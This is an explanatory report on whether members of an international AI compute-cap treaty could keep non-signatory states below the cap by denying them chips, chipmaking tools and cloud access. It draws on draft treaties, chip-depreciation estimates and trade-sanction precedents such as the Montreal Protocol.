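# Enforcing AI compute caps against non-signatory states by denying them chips

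## What a compute cap is and why outsiders threaten it

A compute cap is a treaty limit on the total number of operations a developer may use to train one AI model. "Compute" is short for computing power. Supporters argue that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and that governments can measure the size of a run even though nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model.

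A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that stays out (an outsider) can let its companies train whatever models they can afford. Members could respond with supply denial, which means refusing to supply outsiders with advanced chips, the machines that make them, or rented time on chips in members' data centres. Analysts disagree about what this could achieve. Some think it could hold outsiders below the cap for many years. Others value it mainly as leverage, to be given up when a state joins. Sceptics expect it at most to delay outsiders while they build their own chip industries.

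### Counting operations

A cap is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate that training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six go into predicting the next token, and four into working out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector who cannot see the model can reach a similar figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of that speed actually used. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is hardware as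 fast as a single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

One detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban every new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

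That is a low ceiling. The draft estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and that a thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ in roughly a month. Because the cap limits total compute, and the number of chips only determines how fast that total accumulates, an outsider with few chips can still exceed the cap if it is willing to wait. Denying it chips therefore makes a forbidden run take longer.

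FLOP are also an imperfect measure of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would produce what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and allows members to revise the thresholds later, but neither provision binds non-signatories.

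### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Besides compute, a model needs data and algorithms. Those are information, which is easy to copy and send and can't be recalled once shared, while chips are physical goods that must be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how states might check one another's AI development, notes that large clusters of chips need data centres, which are comparatively easy to find, and that inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Most importantly, chips are what the brief calls "excludable", meaning that an owner can keep others from using them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, also makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

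The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief is about verification among states that have made an agreement, but excludability applies just as directly to states that have not. The brief concedes that excludability makes compute contested, because some governments already restrict exports of key hardware. However, chip denial can only affect what outsiders train next, because a finished model is also information. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both free to download, so every outsider already has access to models that took more training than the MIRI draft would allow.

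### No cap is in force

As of December 2026, no compute-cap treaty is in force. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty for a global cap in November 2023, with a ban above the same 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have taken effect after two ratifications, when nearly every state would still have been outside it.

Governments have since agreed to much less. At their September 2026 summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither limits anyone's training. The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump the same month is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that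 humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), but this doesn't limit training either.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Pacing is weaker than a cap, though. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a three-step version whose last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, states that pacing does not mean halting model training. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

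### The free-rider problem

When a state joins a compute cap, its companies give up better models and the income from them, and its government gives up whatever military or economic edge those models would have brought. Every state benefits from the lower chance of catastrophe, including those that gave up nothing. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A state outside the cap is better placed than most free riders, because it can also sell the products that members have agreed not to make.

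A free rider makes most treaties somewhat less effective, as when one country keeps burning coal despite a climate agreement. MIRI's post on states that stay outside its proposed agreement describes a risk closer to all or nothing, because one incautious project that reached extinction-level capabilities would undo the benefit of every member's sacrifice. Partial membership could even increase the danger, since careful states would slow down while reckless ones kept going.

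If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the first outside state to build it would gain nothing, and a government that believed this would not race to do so. The threat therefore comes from states that think the danger is smaller, or that plan to stop just short of superintelligence. MIRI expects companies in outside states to push close to that point, because they would keep the profits while the damage would fall on everyone.

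Racing ahead is the most obvious harm in the post, but an outsider could threaten the treaty in other ways. It could host secret projects for members, which might move forbidden research out of inspectors' reach, and even the suspicion of this would erode trust among the other members. It could attract researchers, and because few people can advance the most capable systems, a handful of departures might matter a good deal. Its companies, free of compliance costs, could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out or leave. It could also keep improving chips and algorithms, shrinking the cluster that a dangerous run requires, though MIRI thinks a state short of compute would need many years to cancel the members' advantage this way. Monitoring even a harmless outsider costs money. That burden is heaviest in the treaty's early days, when there are many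 outsiders and few members to share the work, and for small countries with little intelligence capacity.

Denying chips to non-signatory states reduces some of these harms more than others. It directly counters the race, and it makes emigration less attractive to researchers, who can do less without chips. It does little about the cost of surveillance and has only some effect on algorithmic research, much of which depends more on ideas than on hardware.

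The fear of being overtaken can also cause harm before any treaty exists. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates are based on the gaps between countries' models in 2025 and assume that the pursuers keep their access to chips, which supply denial would aim to prevent.

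Similar fears shape the current debate in both countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a stop or pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A government with either worry will want to know, before it signs, what will happen to states that don't sign.

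### What members can withhold

Chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access are separate routes to compute, and blocking them takes effect at very different speeds. All three already appear in American policy debate. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei's September essay urged the US government to refuse China both powerful chips and the equipment to make them, to act against smugglers, and to stop Chinese developers from remotely using data centres abroad.

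Cloud access is the quickest to cut. A customer who rents chips loses them when the provider closes the account, so a training run can end the same day. This works only if the provider knows who the customer is and the customer can't get chips elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to escape controls based on where hardware is located or shipped. MIRI proposes that members gather their chips into monitored clusters and check how they are used, partly to stop outsiders from training on them remotely.

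A ban on chip sales takes a few years to work because an outsider keeps every chip it already owns. MIRI expects this stock to dwindle as chips break down and become obsolete, but only breakdowns without replacements reduce how much an outsider can compute. Obsolescence hurts an outsider that wants to compete with the newest models, but an old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new, so a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP becomes no harder to reach. As algorithms improve, the same chips will even train better models each year.

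Denying a state chipmaking tools takes the longest to have an effect. It stops a state without chip factories from slowly building an industry to replace the chips it can no longer buy, but it has no immediate effect on that state. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary AI infrastructure if the world had decommissioned both its existing chips and the industry that supplies them. An export ban is less drastic, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long tool denial might hold.

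The reason to expect chip denial to work is that only a few companies operate at each stage of production, as MIRI details. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC fabricates nearly all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that use light to print the finest circuits on silicon. High-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap with the United States. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting China's access to chips because it competes with Chinese models, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raised that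 objection to Amodei's essay.

### Two kinds of outsider

How well chip denial works depends heavily on whether the target country can make its own AI chips. Most countries cannot, so they must buy or rent them. If sales and rentals are cut off, these countries are left with their ageing stock and whatever gets past the controls. A country with its own chip industry, most clearly China, can keep producing, though perhaps slowly and with worse chips, and an import ban gives its government a reason to spend more on the effort.

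The distinction between countries that make AI chips and countries that import them is partly one of degree, because a country can make chips for years without meeting its own demand. China makes AI chips, but Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

Treaty drafts assume that China joins, while the available evidence comes from attempts to deny chips to China. Scher and colleagues build their coalition around the United States and China. MIRI judges that with those two and their close allies inside, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, so nearly every country left outside would depend on imports. Since 2022, however, the United States has been trying to keep advanced chips and tools from China. *Hard Then, Harder Now*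 (2025) traces that effort from the first Trump administration's restrictions on particular firms, notably the telecoms company Huawei, through a dramatic expansion under Biden, and describes the target as a rival superpower. Poor results against China would not show that denial must fail against a country with no chip factories, but if China declined to join a treaty, its members would face the harder case from the start.

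The purpose also differed. Chhabra spoke of maintaining and extending America's lead, and the United States accepted no limit on its own training in return. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony", and Stan quotes Chinese commentators who complained that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. Members of a cap treaty would deny outsiders compute that they had also agreed to limit for themselves, which no government has yet tried.

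## The case that suppliers can keep outsiders below the cap

MIRI is the most confident that members could cope with states that refuse to sign. It argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", because a coalition that controls chips, chip factories and cloud access can turn a solo attempt at superintelligence into "a visible, difficult, losing bet". It adds that many of the problems outsiders could cause are "moot if they simply don't have the chips". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, covers the narrower question of whether the technical means of enforcement exist. Koopmanschap and Barten think they do for new chips, because they expect the supply chain to be concentrated enough today for members to keep every new AI chip under control.

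### What members would refuse to sell

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues governs trade, mainly through a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse to license an export unless someone makes a special case for it. The treaty's technical body would authorise and track sales. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could veto its decisions.

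| Goods | Sale to a member | Sale to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction under this article | Only with authorisation and tracking |

Under the draft treaty, members would let one another keep AI chips because inspectors could check how the chips were used. Outsiders admit no inspectors, so nobody could check chips in their countries. Article I states the general principle that only members may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This gives states a reason to join, and the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies on a similar bargain. Outsiders could still rent members'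 monitored chips through the cloud, unless members chose to ban that too.

The controls on other advanced chips affect much more ordinary trade, because they cover any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, including the processors in most phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues say in their notes on definitions that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other chips, and their definition of an AI chip includes hardware that engineers could repurpose. Elsewhere they say today's AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The two remarks are compatible, because a customs officer could probably recognise a current Nvidia product, but a buyer who couldn't get one would start looking for chips that fall just short of the definition.

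Chipmaking tools get the strictest treatment, even between members. An AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so a mistaken sale does limited harm, but a factory can make chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a state that joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves. The Council would therefore weigh the risk that a buyer might divert the machines or withdraw. Taken literally, the clause would let Beijing block a Dutch lithography machine bound for a factory in Arizona and let Washington block one bound for Shanghai, which neither government would readily accept.

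A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The authors concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under sanctions.

If inspectors could not track a factory's output, Article VI would also require the factory to stop making AI chips until they could. The Council could limit yearly production, allowing enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, so that no member could stockpile chips for rapid AI development after withdrawing. If monitoring and the fight against smuggling both proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end all production of new AI chips. They would rather avoid this because the world would lose any benefits from the chips' permitted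 uses.

These production limits would affect outsiders indirectly, by leaving fewer chips for smugglers to divert. But a halt order does not bind factories in non-signatory countries.

### Why an outsider's computing power should shrink

The argument starts from the bottlenecks in lithography, fabrication and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten add advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC dominates it, and no alternative currently matches its scale or yield. An outsider that wanted competitive chips of its own would need a substitute at every stage, because one missing input would hold up the rest. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain as an exception.

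With so few plants to watch, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. Under the draft, monitoring would start when the processor and memory are made and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chip is installed in a declared data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. These rules would keep outsiders from buying scrap chips and repairing them.

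Once new chips stop arriving, an outsider has only its existing stock, which MIRI expects to "gradually diminish over time". There is little evidence on how quickly chips break down.

The faster estimate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 graphics processors between 2012 and 2019. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an analysis in which Titan's processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. It therefore assumes that computing hardware wears out at a rate of 0.3 a year, which would halve a stock in about 2.3 years. Titan may be a poor guide to current chips, because some of its early processors failed much sooner than its operators expected, and the replacements from 2017 lasted longer.

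*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, work their processors hard for five or six years and then give them lighter duties for several more. That service life doesn't show how many individual chips the operators replaced along the way, and an outsider could not get replacements. Still, a service life of around ten years suggests that wearing out could take perhaps three times as long as the Titan figure implies.

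Even at the faster rate of 0.3 a year, chip failures would take well over a decade to bring a country with a fairly modest stock below a cap as low as the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP. If a country started with 10,000 H100s and could never replace one, about 900 would still work after eight years and about 100 after fifteen. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would reach the cap in 117 days. On the same assumptions, the original 10,000 would together perform about 10²⁷ operations before they all failed, enough for a thousand runs at the cap.

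Erdil and colleagues estimate that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand H100s would need more than a year and a half to match it, even if none failed. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP. A single run of that size would take the shrinking stock of 10,000 chips more than ten years.

MIRI claims that outsiders without many chips could not train frontier models (the most advanced of their time) "on reasonable time scales". This is easier to defend than a claim that they would stay below 10²⁴ FLOP.

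Leakage also determines how far an outsider's stock of chips shrinks. If a fixed share of chips fails each year, the stock levels off when arrivals equal breakdowns, at a size equal to the number of chips arriving each year divided by the wear rate. An outsider that smuggled in 300 H100s a year would end up with about 1,000 working chips at the Titan rate, or 3,000 if chips lasted ten years on average. Either stock could exceed the draft's cap within a month, so denial would have to block nearly all smuggling to enforce a cap this low.

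Obsolescence probably adds less than MIRI implies. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) found that the memory size and bandwidth of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, and that their computing performance grew faster. An outsider with old hardware would fall behind at roughly that pace.

However, the pace depends on continued research, and Article VIII of the draft would forbid members to design faster or more efficient AI chips. If members obeyed, their chips would stop improving, and an outsider's old chips would remain closer to the best available. The ban makes sense because efficient chips make secret data centres easier to hide, but it weakens this part of the case for denial.

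### Controlling new chips and finding hidden ones

As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become dangerous, so enforcement has to cover them too. Koopmanschap and Barten examine which methods would still work at ever smaller scales. They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, stopping new chips from reaching unmonitored hands, and finding chips already hidden. For each problem, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a method stops being effective.

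As clusters get smaller, finding hidden chips fails before tracking new ones does. Cooling equipment and power demand reveal a large cluster, but detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Tracking depends less on cluster size, because inspectors would register every chip at the factory, however many its buyer planned to use. If tracking worked, members would need to search for hidden chips only when the treaty began, since no chips could be added to the hidden stock afterwards.

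Tracking weakens somewhat as the threshold falls. Chips are easier to steal in transit when a thief needs fewer of them, and a secret chip factory is more practical if it can be smaller and simpler. Koopmanschap and Barten answer that even a small secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied, so the search for clusters would still fail before the search for factories did. They don't expect secret factories to be able to make frontier AI chips in the coming years.

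This reasoning applies better to secret projects inside member states than to outsiders. In their scheme, members either bring a hidden cluster under monitoring or dismantle it. A government that never signed can refuse both, and may not bother to hide its chips. Their fallback of halting production likewise works only if members can reach the factories. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they acknowledge might constrain the scheme before the technical limits do.

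Few of the eight proposals they compare include a worked-out policy on trade with outsiders. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include export controls on AI chips. Two include export controls on chipmaking tools, and two would cap chip production. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues covers chips other than AI chips or mentions restricting outsiders' cloud access, and it treats the cloud restriction as optional.

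The low counts don't show that the other authors considered export controls and rejected them, since four of the eight proposals concentrate on verification and don't specify a compute threshold. Most of the detailed thinking about enforcing a cap by denying chips comes from a small group of researchers. Of the three proposals with chip controls, Aaron Scher is the first author of two, and the third, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI research.

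Al Ramiah and colleagues add a three-tier list of chipmaking goods to track and control. The first tier contains the main machines and design tools, including EUV lithography systems, chip-design software and inspection instruments. The second covers parts and supplies such as photomasks (the stencils that carry a circuit's pattern), very pure gases and light-sensitive coatings. The third covers packaging equipment. Controlling the second tier could matter a good deal against an outsider that already has a factory, because the factory keeps needing supplies long after its machines are in place. On finished chips, they are more permissive than the MIRI draft. They would classify buyers and give each a quota, so an outsider that members trusted could still buy a limited number.

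### If China stays outside

The argument assumes that the United States and China are both members, and Scher and colleagues write that any viable agreement would need both. China's membership would bring control over Chinese factories. The two governments would also run parallel intelligence efforts to catch violators, and most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both of them.

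The draft would invite Taiwan to adhere without signing, much as Taiwan now accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without such an arrangement, Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would itself count as an outsider. Beijing's consent would presumably make one easier to reach.

If China did not join, members would still control most of the bottlenecks, because the leading suppliers are American, Taiwanese, Dutch or South Korean and could refuse to sell to anyone outside. But members could no longer track every new chip, because Chinese factories would keep producing them. China's stock would settle at the level its own output could sustain. For illustration, if China made 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and each lasted ten years on average, it would end up with about a million. Denial might slow the growth of China's computing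 power considerably, but it could not hold China under 10²⁴ FLOP, which DeepSeek had already passed with R1.

China could also sell or rent chips to other outsiders, which would give countries with no chip industry another source. For now China has few to spare, judging by how many Nvidia chips its own companies have tried to buy. Denial could still work against a small importing country while that shortage lasted, but members would not control how long it lasted or whether Beijing chose to supply chips anyway.

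### Sanctions and sabotage in reserve

None of these authors relies only on denying chips. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. They consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so a similar record would be a failure.

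Article XII of their draft therefore backs the export controls with coercion. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, and credible evidence showed that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. In an emergency they could skip the earlier steps. These measures apply to outsiders as well as members. The threshold for action is quite low because, under the draft's definitions, members would assume that any unauthorised AI development in breach of the training limits was aimed at superintelligence.

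The draft sets conditions on the use of force. Force must be necessary and proportionate, members must state publicly what would make them stop, and they may not use it to annex territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a target that never signed would not have made that promise, and China, if it were the target, has nuclear weapons.

Timing is another difficulty. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a run at the cap in little more than a day, long before sanctions had any effect. The threat of sanctions would have to deter the run beforehand, or members would have to act against the chips before anyone used them. Denying chips helps by keeping clusters small, which lengthens a forbidden run and gives members more time to notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow after members detect a violation.

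*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposes combining chip controls with the threat of sabotage, but it directs the threat at major powers and the controls at terrorists and small pariah states. Under this approach, members would rely mainly on the threat of sabotage if China stayed outside a cap, and on withholding chips if a small importing country did.

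## The case for trading chips for membership

A country that has to import its chips could end the denial at any time by joining the treaty. Some researchers think this is the best reason to withhold chips. They think an embargo that leaks could still succeed, as long as it made staying out less attractive than joining.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes the fullest version of this idea, a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement. Its model is Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Belfield summarises it, Article III bars parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian material stays out of weapons. A new International AI Agency would write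 similar safeguards for AI. Parties would then sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states the agency found compliant, and a state that failed could fix the problems and reapply.

Article III is somewhat narrower than Belfield's condition, which covers a country's whole system for regulating advanced AI. It requires safeguards only on the exported material, so a state outside the treaty can still buy if it accepts inspection of what it buys.

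The Secure Chips Agreement would also be less restrictive than a compute cap. Developers planning very large training runs (above 10²⁶ FLOP by the standard of 2024) would have to notify their government, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and submit it to independent tests. A company could still train a model of any size if its regulator accepted the risks. A country would therefore give up much less by joining than by accepting the MIRI draft's outright ban.

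Belfield expects the agreement to grow out of existing American export controls in four phases:

1. Suppliers give every state-of-the-art chip a unique ID and record each transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder of a missing chip is responsible for it. Auditors check chips at random, which would probably be enough because a frontier training run needs so many of them.
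3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip could prove its location by how quickly it answers a coded challenge, or stop working unless the supplier keeps renewing an electronic certificate. Limits on the connections between chips could keep a buyer from joining them into a large cluster.
4. Members withhold chips from any state that does not take part in the International AI Agency.

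The first three phases would be useful to the United States even without a treaty, because they make smuggling harder. Only the last phase turns export controls into a reason to join the treaty. The certificates in phase three could matter most for bargaining, because a supplier normally loses control of a chip once the buyer has it. However, the certificates still need to be developed and would not affect chips that countries already own.

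Phase four targets what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated, much as a tax haven attracts money. Belfield argues that self-interest would lead supplier states to refuse to equip a haven, because it would threaten their security and undercut their companies. This seems right for suppliers that already regulate AI strictly. A supplier with few rules would have less to lose from a haven and might see it as a good customer.

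Belfield also claims that buyers can't stockpile state-of-the-art chips for long, because each generation soon goes out of date. As with MIRI's point about obsolescence, this gives suppliers leverage mainly over governments that want to compete at the frontier.

The embargo would cover only state-of-the-art AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them. Belfield and co-authors put these chips at less than 1% of those made with processes finer than 7 nanometres, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. The MIRI draft would control far more of the chip trade. A narrow embargo costs the suppliers less, so they are more likely to carry it out, but it also takes less away from the country they want to persuade.

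### When joining pays

The theory behind such proposals comes from environmental economics. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may be enough to sustain full cooperation, provided the treaty has a minimum participation clause, so that it takes effect only once enough states have joined. If the threat works, every state joins and none has to restrict trade.

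Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that without sanctions, the free-rider problem is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Sanctions on non-signatories make the decision to join more like a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most others are doing.

Suppose five states supply chips and an importing country gets 2 units of value a year from each, or 10 in all. If it joins the cap treaty, it can keep buying from all five and still gets 10. If it stays out, it gains something extra by exceeding the cap but loses 2 for every supplier that has joined and stopped selling to it. The example ignores the safety that comes from other states' restraint, because the country benefits from that whether or not it joins.

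| Suppliers in the treaty | Joining | Staying out, if exceeding the cap is worth 3 | Staying out, if it is worth 7 | Staying out, if it is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

A country joins once the number of suppliers that have joined passes a tipping point, which is the country's gain from exceeding the cap divided by its loss per supplier. If the gain is 3 and the loss per supplier is 2, the tipping point is 1.5, so the country joins once two suppliers have. If the gain is 7, the tipping point is 3.5, so four suppliers have to join. If the gain is 12, the tipping point is 6, and the country stays out even if all five suppliers refuse to sell.

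A minimum participation clause could keep the treaty from taking effect until it reached the tipping point. Until then, no supplier would give up any sales, so none would have to go first and hope that others followed. Real suppliers are far from equal, though. Taiwan's refusal would hurt an importer much more than most other suppliers' would, because TSMC is based there.

The last column of the table shows the serious problem for a cap on AI. Cooperation is often harder to achieve when there is more to gain from it, which Barrett calls "an important yet depressing result". Only a stiff penalty deters free riding in such cases, but stiff penalties also hurt the states that impose them, which makes the threat less believable. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting military dominance would value exceeding the cap enormously. It would change its mind only if it came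 to share MIRI's view that nobody can win such a race.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming that the country can exceed the cap with chips it already owns or can smuggle in. If a forbidden run needed newly imported chips, every refusal to sell them would also shrink the gain from the run, and a complete embargo would eliminate that gain, however large. So the inducement works much better when denying chips also makes it fairly hard to exceed the cap, which is more likely with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP than with one of 10²⁴.

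The loss from being denied chips might also grow over time. If AI becomes more valuable, so will the chips that run permitted models in hospitals, offices and armies. The tipping point depends on the ratio between the two amounts, and it isn't obvious which would grow faster.

Members could make joining more attractive by weakening the treaty. Barrett notes that a treaty can attract every country and still fail if it does so by requiring too little of them. A very high cap would attract many members because they would give up little by joining, but it might permit the training runs the treaty was meant to prevent.

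A state that joins could still cheat. The worst it could do is behave as if it had never joined, so Barrett reasons that a penalty strong enough to deter states from staying out will also deter cheating. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that trade restrictions must then apply to members who break the rules, because otherwise a state could join just to escape the restrictions. Belfield's design addresses this by making chip sales depend on compliance as well as signing.

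A single tipping point is also too simple when countries differ. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models a climate treaty between two groups of countries with different fuel demand and different exposure to environmental damage. The threat of an embargo sustained the treaty in some cases but was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive in others. Chip importers probably differ at least as much. A poor country with no plans to train large models gives up almost nothing by joining a cap, while a rich one with big data centres might refuse to join for years.

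### Two treaties that restrict trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to use trade in this way. Article 4 bans parties from trading those chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-parties. It exempts non-parties that can show they are meeting the limits.

South Korea's decision to join is often credited to this rule. According to a 1997 review by the OECD, South Korea's production of the chemicals grew from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to the American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992.

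Refusing to sell South Korea the chemicals would probably have achieved little, because it could soon have made enough of its own. It had more to fear from losing its customers. An outsider with its own chip industry, such as China, would be in a similar position. To put pressure on it, members might have to refuse its AI products as well, which would be hard. The protocol's negotiators had also intended to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and Barrett reports that experts found this impracticable. Members would have much the same trouble with an AI service, because a customer can't tell from its answers how much compute was used to train it.

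The Montreal threat, which members never had to use, was also unusually believable. Barrett explains that production and use of the chemicals would otherwise have shifted to non-parties, so members stood to gain by carrying out the threat. Chip suppliers would lose sales by withholding chips, although their own AI companies would gain some protection from unregulated rivals.

It is hard to say how much of the protocol's success came from Article 4. The OECD lists several other reasons for South Korea to join, including help with the costs, access to substitute technologies and a ten-year grace period for developing countries. The timing also suggests that the trade rule was not enough on its own. It was in the original text, but very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before a meeting in London in 1990. China and India had made clear they would join only if they received enough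 financial help. Rich countries agreed to pay for a Multilateral Fund, and membership then rose quickly.

According to the OECD review, the fund brought in China and India, and the trade rule then made joining worthwhile for almost every other country. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members, as in the tipping point example above. But the review concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the fund from those of the trade rule.

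Broader studies also suggest that trade restrictions attract members, but the evidence is not conclusive. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 environmental treaties from 1945 to 2015 and found that those with more trade restrictions attracted more new members. It gives the example of a tuna convention that restricts imports of fish caught by ships from non-member countries. Owners of the penalised ships pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras and Panama were among those that did. Data-centre companies cut off from new chips might lobby in the same way. However, the association may not be causal, because negotiators may be more willing to include trade restrictions in treaties that many countries already want to join. The study also cites earlier work by Beron and colleagues, who dispute that the trade rules made the Montreal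 Protocol more attractive.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, note that few studies of the Montreal Protocol use rigorous methods for identifying causes. They found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the protocol's amendments faster, especially when those agreements had clauses about ozone. This suggests that members of a cap treaty could give non-signatories more to lose by linking the treaty to trade more broadly, though a wider threat would cost members more to carry out.

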